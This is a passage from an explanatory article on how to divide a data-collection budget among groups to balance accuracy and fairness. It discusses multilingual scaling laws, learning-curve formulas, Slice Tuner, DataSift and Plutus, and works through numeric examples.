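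loss = L₀ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. The second term is the loss added by limited capacity, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the second term by about 16% but lowers the third by about 5%, because what the model learns from one language partly carries over to others.

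To quadruple the number of languages without raising the loss in any of them, developers would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. The formula describes adding languages in equal amounts, so it does not directly predict the effect of adding text in the largest language.

Smaller models are more likely to run out of capacity. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) took models already trained on general text and trained them further on mathematics and on calling software functions. As languages were added to this further training, accuracy generally rose or held steady, and languages with little data gained most. The one clear exception was the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which improved on function calls up to four or five languages and then got slightly worse. However, *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026),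 which used mostly synthetic text, found that learning two languages did not necessarily cause interference in small models.

Groups can still compete for a model's capacity even where majority data is useful overall. The 10.6-billion-parameter model has 256 small networks, called experts, in each layer, and a router sends each token to eight of them. Tarun and colleagues adjusted the router during training so that it favoured certain experts for each language. Swahili made up 0.85% of the text and had 3.1% of the experts, while English made up 63.2% of the text and had 44.5% of the experts.

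Average loss for the seven smaller languages fell by 0.29%, and English improved slightly too. When the researchers let English use all the experts freely, the gain for the smaller languages fell to 0.13%. So English was taking up capacity that these languages could use, even though the same model did worse when the researchers removed English text. The gains are small, however. When all the smaller languages shared one set of experts, a simpler arrangement, an ordinary model needed only about 2.7% more training to match it.

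Separating the languages completely did not work as well. When Tarun and colleagues restricted each language to its own experts, results were better than the ordinary model's for only three of the eight languages, and the average for the smaller languages was slightly worse. Complete separation ends the competition between languages, but it also prevents the model from applying what it has learned from one language to another.

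How much one language benefits from another's data depends on the pair. Longpre and colleagues found an average transfer score of −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. Belonging to the same language family also helped, but less. Both averages are negative, so a shared script does not guarantee a benefit. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it gained in return.

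Large, varied majority data can sometimes make up for being less similar to the smaller groups' data. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on Slavic languages, and on languages written in Cyrillic, with either English or Russian as the majority. English and Russian worked about equally well for the smaller languages when the majority's share of the training data was 50% or less. At 60% and above, when the smaller languages had little text left, Russian was slightly better. Splitting the majority equally between English and Russian gave the lowest loss for both sets of languages.

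## How should a fixed budget be divided between groups?

Suppose the app company can afford a fixed number of records and must decide how many to buy from each region. It needs to estimate how much each group would gain from more data. It can do this with a learning curve, which plots a group's loss against its number of training examples. Slice Tuner also uses such curves.

Learning curves usually fall steeply and then flatten. In the star-rating example, suppose the company keeps a separate average for each group, and ratings within each group have a variance of 1. A group with n_g ratings then has an excess risk of 1/n_g. The first 100 ratings bring this down to 0.01, and the next 100 reduce it by another 0.005. Once the group has 900 ratings, 100 more reduce it by only about 0.0001, because each new rating barely changes the average.

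Researchers often describe these curves with a power law:

loss = a × n^(−b) + c

Here c is a floor that more data cannot lower, and b sets how quickly the loss approaches it. If b is 1, doubling the data halves the part of the loss above the floor. If b is 0.5, halving that part takes four times as much data, and if b is 0.1, it takes about a thousand times as much.

### Which gaps can more data close?

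Chen and colleagues use their split of each group's loss into noise, bias and variance to explain the gap between two groups:

gap = | (noise₁ − noise₂) + (bias₁ − bias₂) + (variance₁ − variance₂) |

More data reduces variance but not noise. It reduces bias only if the learning method can fit more complicated patterns as the data grows, which a straight line cannot do.

These differences can also cancel out. Suppose one group has noise of 0.10 and variance of 0.06, while the other has noise of 0.15 and variance of 0.01. Both have a loss of 0.16, so there is no gap. With unlimited data the variance disappears and the losses fall to 0.10 and 0.15. Both groups are better off, but there is now a gap of 0.05 between them.

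In a test on US census records, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among people who did, it missed 38.8% of the men and 44.8% of the women. Going from 1,000 training records to 10,000 cut the gap in this miss rate by 40%. They estimated from fitted curves that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points, compared with 6 for the data they had. The gap in the false alarm rate was already 7.8 points, and they estimated that it would settle at about 8. So more of the same data might close a third of the first gap and none of the second. Even the first estimate is shaky, because the women's miss rate has a margin of error of 6.4 percentage points.

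The forecast assumes that new records come from the same population as the old ones, so about two-thirds would still be men's. It therefore estimates the value of a larger dataset with the same mix of groups, but doesn't show how to divide a budget between them.

Chen and colleagues did change the mix in a smaller test, where a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the model's errors were larger on those. They kept 1,939 reviews of men's books and increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. By the end, the model's error was far lower on women's books than on men's, so equal accuracy required fewer reviews of women's books than of men's.

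### A learning curve that includes other groups' data

The curves that Chen and colleagues fit to each group depend only on that group's own examples. Rolf and colleagues add a term for data from everyone:

group loss ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total across all groups. The first term is the part of the loss that only the group's own data can reduce, the second is the part that any group's data can reduce, and the third, δ, is the part that no amount of data can reduce. The coefficients σ² and τ² set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents p and q set how fast they shrink.

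If developers train a separate model for each group, other groups' data has no effect, so τ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model ignores it, σ is zero and only the total amount of data matters. Most shared models should fall between these two cases.

### The best split for overall accuracy

Suppose 90% of the company's customers are American, and the company can collect 1,000 ratings in total to estimate a separate average for each group. The table shows the excess risk for three ways of dividing the ratings between the groups.

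| Ratings from the minority | Minority's excess risk | Majority's excess risk | Average over all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 0.0100 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |
| 250 (25%) | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 |
| 500 (50%) | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

Dividing the ratings in proportion to the customer population gives the minority 10% of them, but giving it 25% is better for customers overall. Compared with the proportional split, an equal split does just as well overall and cuts the minority's excess risk by 80%.

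The reason is diminishing returns. When the minority has 100 ratings and the Americans have 900, an extra minority rating reduces the minority's risk about 80 times as much as an extra American rating reduces the Americans' risk. Although there are nine times as many American customers, the extra minority rating still reduces overall risk about nine times as much. This advantage shrinks as the minority's share of the ratings grows, and disappears when the minority has 250 ratings and the Americans have 750.

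The same reasoning works for the general formula. With a fixed total, the second and third terms are the same for every split, so only the first term matters. The benefit to the whole population of one more example from a group is proportional to

population share × σ² × n_g^(−(p+1))

At the best split this benefit is equal for all groups, because otherwise the company could gain by moving an example from one group to another. If all groups have the same p, it follows that

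share of the data ∝ (population share × σ²)^(1/(p+1))

If a group makes up 10% of the population and has the same σ as everyone else, the two groups' shares at p = 1 should be in the ratio √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3. The small group should then supply 25% of the data. Its best share falls to about 19% at p = 0.5 and 12% at p = 0.1. A company that cares only about overall accuracy therefore has a reason to over-represent a small group, but the reason is weaker when learning is slow (low p).

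The small group's share of the budget also depends on its σ. With p = 1, the share rises from 25% to 40% if the group's σ² is four times the majority's, and falls to 10% if its σ² is one ninth of the majority's.

Rolf and colleagues prove that if σ is equal for all groups, any group whose share of the population is average or smaller should supply at least as large a share of the data. Some larger groups should be over-represented too. If four groups make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population and p = 1, their best shares of the data are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%.

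These shares describe the finished training set, so a company that already has data must subtract the records it holds from each group's target. For example, it might have 900 American records and 100 from other countries, and want other countries to make up 25% of the finished set. If it buys 1,000 more records, 400 should come from other countries and 600 from America. If it can afford only 200, all of them should come from other countries.

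### When everyone gets the same answer

The argument for over-representing a small group assumes that the model has something to learn about each group separately. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for surveys that estimate a single average for a whole population:

share of the sample ∝ population share × standard deviation within the group

If ratings vary equally in both groups, a group that is 10% of the population should supply 10% of the sample. With 1,000 ratings, the variance of the estimated overall average is 0.0010 at that share, 0.0011 at 25% and 0.0016 at 50%. The minority's average makes up only a tenth of the overall average, so errors in it have little effect. Neyman's rule gives the minority 25% of the sample only if the standard deviation of its ratings is three times the majority's.

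Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, derive the best split for a single linear model that must serve two groups, as US law may require of lenders. The developer first chooses how much weight to give each group's error, and training applies those weights whatever the groups' sizes in the data. Extra majority data therefore does not pull the model towards the majority, whereas it does when training minimises average loss. Each group's best sample size is proportional to its chosen weight, the standard deviation of its outcomes around the model's best predictions, and a measure of how widely its inputs vary. If the weights are population shares and the groups are otherwise alike, the best split is proportional to those shares.

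This rule applies when the developer already knows how each group's inputs vary, as a lender might if it has application details for everyone but repayment records for only a few borrowers. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate this, and a poor estimate adds a second error because the best compromise between the groups depends on how their inputs vary. This error grows with the squared difference between the groups' coefficients and is smallest when the samples are equal in size. So the more the coefficients differ, the closer the best split is to half and half.

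Fallah and colleagues checked both results in simulations. With known inputs, the best share for one group was about 71%, close to the 73% they had calculated. With unknown inputs, the best share moved towards 50% as the groups' coefficients diverged. Both results apply to two groups whose examples cost the same. The second relies on bounds on the error, so it predicts which way the best share shifts more reliably than its exact value. Equal samples also don't guarantee equal treatment, since the same error in the shared coefficients causes larger prediction errors in a group whose inputs vary more.

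### Does other groups' data help in practice?

Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets, each divided into two groups. The tasks were to predict whether the subject of a photograph travels by air or land, whether a skin lesion is malignant, what rating a book reviewer gave, whether a student earned a certificate in an online course, and whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained models on many subsets, varying both the total size and the mix of groups, and let p and q differ between groups.

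| Task | Group | σ² | p | τ² | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air or land | Animals | 1.9 | 0.47 | 0 | – |
| | Vehicles | 1.6 | 0.54 | 0 | – |
| Skin lesions | Aged 55 or over | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0 | – |
| | Under 55 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Book ratings | History | 0.16 | 0.074 | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| | Fantasy | 0.62 | 0.020 | 3.1 | 0.39 |
| Online courses | Secondary education or less | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
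| | More education | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Income | Women | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| | Men | 0.066 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

(The paper labels the coefficients σ and τ, but they give realistic error rates only if they stand for σ² and τ², so the table treats them that way.)

Photographs of vehicles apparently didn't help the model with animals, or photographs of animals with vehicles. On the other three non-medical tasks, data from either group helped both. On the skin-lesion task, the benefit was one-sided. Starting from 2,000 images of each age group, the fitted values imply that adding 4,000 images of older patients would cut the loss for younger patients from about 0.148 to 0.138, while adding 4,000 images of younger patients would leave the loss for older patients unchanged.

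The individual values are less reliable than these contrasts. For women in the income data, p is so small that increasing their records from 50 to 10,000 lowers the first term only from about 0.073 to 0.066. A term that falls this slowly is hard to distinguish from a floor, and the fitted floor for women is zero. Rolf and colleagues warn that a range of values can fit the data. The rule for the best split also assumes that the groups have equal exponents, but the exponents differ in every dataset. When they differ, the best split changes with the size of the dataset.

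With the total amount of data fixed, overall loss changed little in all five datasets as long as the split wasn't extreme, though the losses of individual groups could change considerably. This result doesn't depend on the fitted values. Overall loss on the photographs rose sharply when animals supplied less than 10% or more than 80% of the data, and overall loss on the skin lesions rose when older patients supplied less than 20%. Developers can therefore often choose a split that is fairer between groups without reducing overall accuracy much. Reweighting and group-robust training helped most when one group's share was very small, but they helped less than a well-chosen split did.

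### Choosing a split from a pilot sample

Rolf and colleagues returned to the book reviews to test whether a small sample could guide a larger collection. They took 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, and fitted the formula to models trained on subsets of them. They then calculated which mix would minimise the loss on the worse-served genre, collected a new training set with that mix, and trained a model on it. They repeated the procedure ten times.

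For all four sizes of new dataset, this method on average gave the worse-served genre a lower loss than an equal split or a split proportional to each genre's number of reviews on the site. It did not raise overall loss, but the share of history reviews it recommended varied greatly.

| Size of new training set | Lowest recommended share | Highest recommended share | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
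| 5,000 | 0.02% | 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 14% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% | 82% | 7% |

For the largest set, the formula recommended less than one history review based on one pilot sample and 32,800 based on another. Even for the smallest set, every recommendation was for 200 history reviews or fewer, which is below the minimum of 250 reviews per genre in the subsets used to fit the formula. The researchers advise treating such recommendations as one signal among several, particularly if the new dataset will be much larger than the pilot.

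The best shares for history are so low because fantasy ratings were slightly harder to predict. History was the smaller genre on the site, so helping the worse-served group here meant collecting even more reviews from the larger group, fantasy. The benefit was small. The fitted values in the table above imply that, with 40,000 reviews, cutting history's share from 50% to 5% reduces the average error on fantasy by less than 0.01 of a star.

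Alloula and colleagues had more trouble fitting the same formula to their own results. Small changes in the fitting method or the choice of data points changed the fitted values a great deal. For groups whose results barely change with their share of the data, such as men and women in the chest X-rays, there was no clear curve to fit.

### Harm that the formula cannot represent

If the company adds American records and leaves the others unchanged, the formula's first term and floor stay the same for the minority, and the second term falls or stays the same. The predicted loss for the minority therefore cannot rise, whatever coefficients the company chooses, so the formula cannot represent a case in which majority data harms the minority.

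Rolf and colleagues found that skin images from one study worsened their model's performance on images from other studies. That study, SONIC, was the largest in their data and supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Every SONIC image showed a benign lesion, and coloured dots made the images easy to recognise. Removing the SONIC images from training raised the AUC for images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. They kept the number of training steps about the same, so the model saw each remaining image more often, which may account for part of the gain. They conclude that the formula is too simple when one group's data affects another group differently than data in general does.

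The fitted values can hide such harm. Rolf and colleagues did not allow τ² to be negative, so the fit gives τ² = 0 both when other groups' data raises a group's loss and when it has no effect. The zeros for animals, vehicles and older patients in the table could reflect either.

A planner can also mistake the pull towards the majority for a shortage of minority data. With one shared star rating and a true difference of half a star, the minority's excess risk was 0.2035 when it supplied 100 of 1,000 ratings and 0.0635 when it supplied 500. A curve of the form σ² × n_min^(−p) passes through both points when p is about 0.72. If the company doubles its original data to 200 minority ratings and 1,800 American ones, the curve predicts a minority risk of 0.123, but the true figure is 0.203 because the minority's share is still 10%.

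### When another group's example is worth more

The formula also implies that replacing one of a group's examples with one from another group never helps that group. Chari, Ba and colleagues (2022) describe an exception in *MIME*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained only on the group for which a task is easier can improve more for that group if its next example comes from the group for which the task is harder. They call the easier group the "majority" and the harder group the "minority", regardless of size.

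The proof concerns a simple classifier that separates two classes with a cut-off. Examples near the ideal cut-off are the most useful for correcting the classifier's cut-off. In the harder group the classes overlap more, so a randomly chosen example is more likely to fall near the ideal cut-off. The proof applies only when the classifier's existing cut-off is already close to the ideal one and the two groups' ideal cut-offs are the same or close together.

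Chari and colleagues then tested neural networks on five datasets where the groups had similar cut-offs, including faces, pets and chest X-rays. They kept the total number of examples fixed and replaced some of the easier group's examples with the harder group's. In 23 of 27 trials, at least one mixture made the model more accurate on the easier group than training on that group alone, with average gains of 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points per dataset. Beyond a certain point, further replacement lowered accuracy on the easier group. In a sixth test, the model had to tell males from females, and chickens were the easier group and humans the harder one. Adding humans only made the model worse on chickens.

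These gains are probably overstated. The researchers compared the best of several mixtures with a single baseline, and for each model they used the highest test accuracy it reached during training. Random variation alone would often make one of the mixtures look better than the baseline. The proof is more reliable but narrow, and it doesn't show that a typical minority example will help a typical majority.

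### Planning with the formula

Under the formula, extra American records can only help or do nothing, so a company relying on it would take as many as it could get if they were free. With a fixed budget, the formula limits American records only because each one takes the place of a record from elsewhere. The resulting split may give the minority too little data when the pull towards the majority is strong and the company wants to protect the worst-served group. When one answer has to serve everyone, it may instead give the minority more than is best for overall accuracy.

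Before using the formula, the company can remove some of the American records, keep all the others, and retrain its model. If the loss for customers elsewhere falls, the formula does not fit. This test may not need many extra training runs, because fitting the formula already requires training on subsets of different sizes and mixtures.

Rolf and colleagues suggest that future versions include a separate term for each other group's data. Such a term could represent harm, but it would add more values to estimate, and the samples already leave the existing values uncertain. A company could instead buy data in small batches and measure each group's loss after every batch. It would then rely less on long-range forecasts and could stop buying American records if they began to make the model worse for other customers.

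## How does Slice Tuner decide how much data to collect?

Slice Tuner combines a learning curve for each group with purchases in small batches. Tae and Whang presented it in 2021 at SIGMOD, a database conference. The user supplies a labelled dataset divided into groups, a type of model to train, the cost of one new example from each group, and a total budget. The user also picks a number, λ (lambda), that sets how much equality between groups matters relative to accuracy. The system outputs how many new examples to buy from each group.

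Slice Tuner does not specify how the user obtains those examples. Whang and colleagues mention finding existing datasets, paying online workers and generating data with a simulator.

### From trial runs to learning curves

To estimate a group's learning curve, Slice Tuner trains the model many times on random subsets of different sizes. After each run, it measures the loss on held-out examples from the group. It then fits a power law to the results:

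loss = b × n^(−a)

Here n is the number of training examples from the group, b sets the height of the curve, and a sets how fast it falls. Suppose a group's loss is 0.60 with 100 examples and 0.45 with 300. The curve through both points has a ≈ 0.26 and b ≈ 2.0, and it predicts a loss of about 0.375 with 600 examples.

Varying the amount of data from one group at a time requires a separate set of training runs for each group. Tae and Whang instead take the same percentage of every group at once, so each run provides a point on every group's curve. With ten groups, this reduces the number of training runs from about 500 to 50.

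### Turning curves into a purchase

The system then chooses the purchase that minimises

Σ Lᵢ + λ × Σ max(0, Lᵢ/A − 1), where Lᵢ = bᵢ × (nᵢ + dᵢ)^(−aᵢ)

subject to Σ Cᵢ × dᵢ = B

For group i, nᵢ is the number of examples the company already has, dᵢ the number it will buy, Cᵢ the cost per example, and Lᵢ the predicted loss after the purchase. A is the average of the groups' losses, and B is the budget. The first sum is the total predicted loss. The second penalizes groups with above-average losses. A group whose loss is 20% above the average adds 0.2 × λ, and a group below the average adds nothing.

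The first sum weights every group equally, so a region with 1% of the customers counts as much as one with 90%. Fallah and colleagues instead let the planner choose each group's weight. If A stays fixed during the calculation, the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum and standard software can find it quickly.

In Tae and Whang's toy case, buying data for one group cuts its loss from 5 to 2 while the other group's loss stays at 3. The average loss before the purchase is 4, so the first group's penalty is 5/4 − 1, or 0.25, and the purchase removes it. The paper's figures imply that the first group's data grew by only half, so its loss fell far faster than usual. With a learning-curve exponent of 0.3, the same improvement would take about 21 times the original amount of data.

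A case with flatter curves shows what λ does. Suppose the app company has 400 records each from Europe and Asia and can afford 400 more, all at the same price. Its curves predict that the loss with n records is 3 × n^(−0.3) for Europe and n^(−0.1) for Asia. Asia's current loss is higher (0.549 versus 0.497), but Europe's falls faster with more data.

| Rule | Bought for Europe | Bought for Asia | Europe's loss | Asia's loss | Gap |
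|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 400 | 0 | 0.404 | 0.549 | 0.145 |
| Equal purchases | 200 | 200 | 0.440 | 0.527 | 0.087 |
| λ = 1 | 162 | 238 | 0.449 | 0.524 | 0.075 |
| λ = 10 | 150 | 250 | 0.452 | 0.523 | 0.071 |

With λ at 0, the whole budget goes to Europe, where it reduces the total loss most, and the gap nearly triples. Setting λ to 1 halves that gap but raises the total loss from 0.953 to 0.973. Going from 1 to 10 changes little, because the penalty stops once Asia's loss falls to the old average of 0.523. Tae and Whang also found in their experiments that raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced unfairness but increased loss.

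### Buying in rounds

If the curves were exact and each group's loss depended only on its own data, the company could solve this problem once and spend the whole budget. Tae and Whang call this the one-shot version. They also offer an iterative version, in which the company buys part of the data, refits the curves and solves the problem again. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) explains that the iterative version is for groups that affect one another, mainly through their relative sizes.

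Refitting after every few examples would take a lot of computation, because each round requires many training runs. Tae and Whang therefore use the change in the imbalance ratio as a rough guide to how much a purchase will affect other groups. The company sets a limit on that change and shrinks any purchase that would exceed it.

In their example, two groups have 10 examples each, so the ratio is 1. The optimisation proposes buying 10 for the first group and 40 for the second, which would give 20 and 50 and raise the ratio to 2.5. With a limit of 1, the ratio may rise only to 2, so the system looks for the fraction x of the purchase at which

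(10 + 40x) / (10 + 10x) = 2

The answer is one half, so the company buys 5 and 20 examples, bringing the groups to 15 and 30. It then refits the curves and repeats the process until the budget runs out. Before the first round, it tops up any very small group, because fitting a curve requires some data. Whang and colleagues say tens of examples are enough in practice.

A tight limit can slow progress. If the app company has 900 American records and 100 others, the ratio is 9. With the limit fixed at 1, the company could buy only 12 records from elsewhere before refitting, even though they would make the data more balanced. With a looser limit, Slice Tuner needs fewer rounds but relies on old curves for longer.

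The ratio can also stay the same when the data changes a lot, because it depends only on the biggest and smallest groups. Suppose three groups have 1,000, 200 and 100 records, and the company buys 800 for the middle one. The ratio stays at 10, so the limit does not apply. But the middle group's share of the data rises from 15% to 48%, and the smallest group's falls from 7.7% to 4.8%. The ratio also does not reflect how similar the groups are, although in Tae and Whang's test on faces, White women benefited from extra images of White men.

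### How much better was it than simpler rules?

Tae and Whang compared Slice Tuner with two simple rules. The first is to buy the same number of examples for every group. The second, which they call water filling, is to buy examples so that the groups' final sizes are as equal as possible. If the app company can buy 1,000 records, equal purchases would leave it with 1,400 American records and 600 others, while water filling would leave it with 1,000 of each.

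The researchers tested Slice Tuner on four datasets: clothing photographs (Fashion-MNIST), a mixture of clothing photographs and handwritten digits (Mixed-MNIST), faces (UTKFace) and census records. They trained small neural networks and averaged the results over ten trials. To collect more faces, they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 4 cents per image. In the optimisation, they assigned higher costs to groups whose faces took longer to find.

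| Dataset | Measure | Equal purchases | Slice Tuner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 3,000 new examples | Loss | 0.355 | 0.341 | 4% |
| | Unfairness | 0.230 | 0.173 | 25% |
| UTKFace | Loss | 0.554 | 0.547 | 1% |
| | Unfairness | 0.081 | 0.071 | 12% |

Accuracy improved only slightly. On UTKFace, the gain was equivalent to raising the probability the network assigns to the correct answer from about 57.5% to 57.9%. Unfairness fell more, so the system's main benefit in these two tests was to make results more even between groups.

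On Mixed-MNIST, Tae and Whang also found that reaching the same loss with the simpler rules would require spending between 15% and 100% more on data. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on the cost of training. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on data with Slice Tuner and would need $11,500 with a simpler rule. If it refits the curves five times, with 50 trainings each time, the saving covers the extra computing only if each training costs less than $6. It is easy to train a small network for less than that, but not a large one.

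Slice Tuner also did better than both simple rules when the groups had only tens of examples and the curves were very noisy. Whang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the curves' relative heights can still be used to find the groups with the highest losses. They expect that even with completely random curves, the system would perform about as well as one of the simple rules.

That expectation may be optimistic because of diminishing returns. Suppose two groups both follow the European curve above, with 400 records each and 400 more to buy. Splitting the new records equally gives a total loss of 0.880, while giving all 400 to one group chosen at random gives 0.901. Errors in the curves can therefore make a purchase worse than an equal split, even if the errors favour no group on average.

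Tae and Whang did not test buying data in the groups' original proportions, which they dismissed as worse than the other two rules. A company that keeps collecting whatever records arrive roughly follows those original proportions. The experiments therefore compare Slice Tuner with other attempts at balance but don't show how much it improves on having no plan.

The two datasets in the table also differ from the app company's case. In Fashion-MNIST, the groups are the types of clothing the network must predict, so buying more examples from one group also makes one answer more common, as it did with the photographs of White men.

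### What a group's own curve leaves out

The optimisation treats groups as independent, so it, like the formula from Rolf and colleagues, never predicts that more American records will raise the loss for other groups. It accounts for such harm only when the company refits the curves after a purchase.

Suppose American records are so cheap that the optimisation recommends collecting a large batch of them, and the loss for other customers rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The new curves start from the higher loss, and the penalty directs more of the next batch to those customers. The company can therefore detect the damage and compensate for it, but the American records that caused it stay in the training set. The company must also spend its whole budget, so the system cannot recommend stopping.

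The shortcut for estimating the curves adds another error. It measures how a group's loss changes when all groups grow together, but the optimisation uses the curve to predict that group's loss when groups grow by different amounts. If a shared model pulls its predictions for the minority towards the majority's pattern, the predicted loss can be far from the actual loss.

In the star-rating example, suppose the company has 900 American ratings and 100 others, and the groups' true averages differ by half a star. The minority's excess risk is 0.2125 when the model is trained on 10% of each group's ratings, and only falls to 0.2035 when it is trained on all of them, because the groups' shares stay the same. A power law through these two points predicts that another 100 minority ratings would reduce the risk by less than 0.003. They would actually reduce it by 0.035, more than 13 times as much,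 because they also weaken the pull towards the majority.

The system would still favour the minority here, because even this flat curve predicts a larger gain per rating than the Americans' curve does. But it would greatly underestimate how much the extra minority ratings would help. When data from one group also helps the others, the curve instead overestimates the effect of a group's own data, because some of the improvement came from the other groups' data. The formula that Rolf and colleagues fitted avoids this by including a separate term for the total amount of data.

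The power law also has no floor, so it implies that enough data can bring any group's loss close to zero. Suppose a group's true loss with n examples is 0.3 + 2/√n, so it can never fall below 0.3. The loss is 0.5 with 100 examples and 0.4 with 400. A power law fitted to these two points predicts a loss of 0.256 with 6,400 examples, but the true loss is 0.325. Refitting gradually corrects the forecast, but meanwhile the penalty keeps directing money to a group that may need better features instead of more examples.

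Finally, developers must define the groups in advance, and no example can belong to two of them. A company concerned about both women and older customers would have to split its data into four groups, such as older women and younger men. Each further feature multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer examples for estimating each group's learning curve.

### A later test on census and credit records

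In *Selective Data Expansion for Model Performance*, Hasan and Pradhan (2024) compared Slice Tuner with their own system, DataSift, on six datasets of census and credit records. They sampled a small training set so that the first model would be biased, then let each method add up to 20% of the examples in a pool ten times as large. One method added examples at random, which is close to the natural-proportions rule that Tae and Whang left out.

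The table shows the accuracy of a logistic regression model before and after these additions.

| Prediction | Before | Random | Slice Tuner | DataSift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (older census data) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Employment | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Public health insurance | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Moving house | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
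| Late credit payments | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Adding records at random gave one or two percentage points higher accuracy than Slice Tuner on five of the six datasets. These differences are small, and the table gives no margins of error, but they suggest that balancing groups does not necessarily improve overall accuracy more than random collection does. This is unsurprising because Slice Tuner's objective counts every group equally, whereas overall accuracy gives large groups more weight.

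Slice Tuner also failed to bring any of the models within Hasan and Pradhan's fairness threshold. It made the model fairer only on the credit data, and they consider that improvement a by-product of reducing loss. Their main measure of fairness was statistical parity, which requires the model to give a positive prediction equally often in both groups. Slice Tuner is designed to equalize losses, which can conflict with statistical parity. In the older income data, 11% of women and a higher share of men earned more than $50,000, so a perfect model would have no loss for either sex but would still violate statistical parity.

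Another test was closer to Slice Tuner's aim. Hasan and Pradhan had divided the data into four groups by a protected attribute, such as sex, and by the correct answer, so high-earning women were one group and high-earning men another. Reducing the gap in loss between these two groups should help the model recognise high earners equally often in both sexes, a standard called true positive rate parity. DataSift again did better than the other methods on this measure.

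DataSift has an advantage, however, because it can inspect individual records before choosing them. It sorts the pool into clusters and chooses which to draw from using a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which favours clusters that have worked well so far but sometimes tries neglected ones. Within a cluster, DataSift takes the records it predicts will reduce the disparity most, and it keeps a batch only if the retrained model is at least as fair as before.

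Slice Tuner decides how many records to buy before anyone has seen them. Hasan and Pradhan assume that the company already has the pool of records and that every record costs the same to use. Their results therefore support inspecting individual records when a company can, but are less useful for deciding how to commission new data at different prices.

They also tested the two simple rules on the older income data. The first model gave positive predictions to women much less often than to men, a disparity of nearly 17%. Adding the whole pool or a random fifth of it left this disparity largely unchanged. Adding equal numbers of men and women improved fairness modestly. Choosing records so that the final numbers were equal improved fairness by 65% but reduced accuracy by 6%. The choice between the two rules can matter a great deal because, where women start with fewer records, adding equal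 numbers still leaves them with fewer.

DataSift's results also depended on batch size. It worked well when each batch was at most 30% of the budget, but batches of about half the budget left too few chances to correct an overshoot, and the model ended up biased in the opposite direction. This supports buying data in rounds, as Slice Tuner does, although DataSift's batches consisted of unusually influential records, so ordinary purchases might overshoot less.

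### Finding the groups and paying for them

Later systems address parts of the problem that Slice Tuner leaves to its user. Plutus, which Chang, Dionysio and colleagues (2024), in *Plutus*, present as a demonstration, searches for badly served groups automatically. It scores each candidate group by

score = α × (group error / average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (size of dataset / size of group − 1)

The user sets α, between 0 and 1, to control how much a high error rate matters relative to a group's size. Any group with a score above zero is worth attention. At α = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the data scores above zero only if its error is more than ten times the average. At α = 0.95, an error about 1.5 times the average is enough. A company looking for poorly served minorities therefore needs a high α, or it will find mainly large groups.

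The user then decides how many examples each group needs, and Plutus searches for a cheap way to buy them. It assumes the company buys from sources that contain a mix of groups. If a source charges C per record and a share P of its records come from the wanted group, each useful record costs C/P on average. Plutus finds the cheapest source for each group, multiplies this cost by the number of records still needed, and starts with the group that has the highest total.

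Suppose the app company needs 200 Asian and 120 African records. One source charges $1 per record, and 10% of its records are Asian and 1% are African. Another charges $3 per record, and 20% of its records are Asian and 15% are African. Asian records are cheapest from the first source, at $10 each, or $2,000 in total. African records are cheapest from the second, at $20 each, or $2,400 in total. Because the African records cost more in total, the company starts with the second source. Many of the records it buys will come from neither group. If those are mostly American, the company must decide whether to train on them, which could cause the harm it was trying to avoid.

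Chang and colleagues cite Slice Tuner for the point that data for one group can change a model's errors on another, but their software, Plutus, does not forecast these changes. It fits no learning curves, and the user must retrain the model to see the effect of each purchase. The paper illustrates Plutus with data on flight delays and police stops, using simulated outside sources, and does not compare the resulting models with Slice Tuner's.

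*Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) analyzes mathematically how to divide a fixed budget between data sources when each source's price and mixture of groups are known. The aim is to minimize the worst-case error in estimating quantities such as average revenue in each customer group. This approach fits markets where no one sells records from a single group, whereas Slice Tuner assumes that the company can buy records from any group it chooses.

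The theory assumes that outcomes within a group have the same distribution in every source. That may be reasonable for two customer databases from the same country. It is less safe for hospitals, where equipment and patients differ between sites, so extra records for a group may improve its estimate less than the theory predicts. The work also concerns estimates of group averages and does not test how well Slice Tuner chooses data for a classifier.

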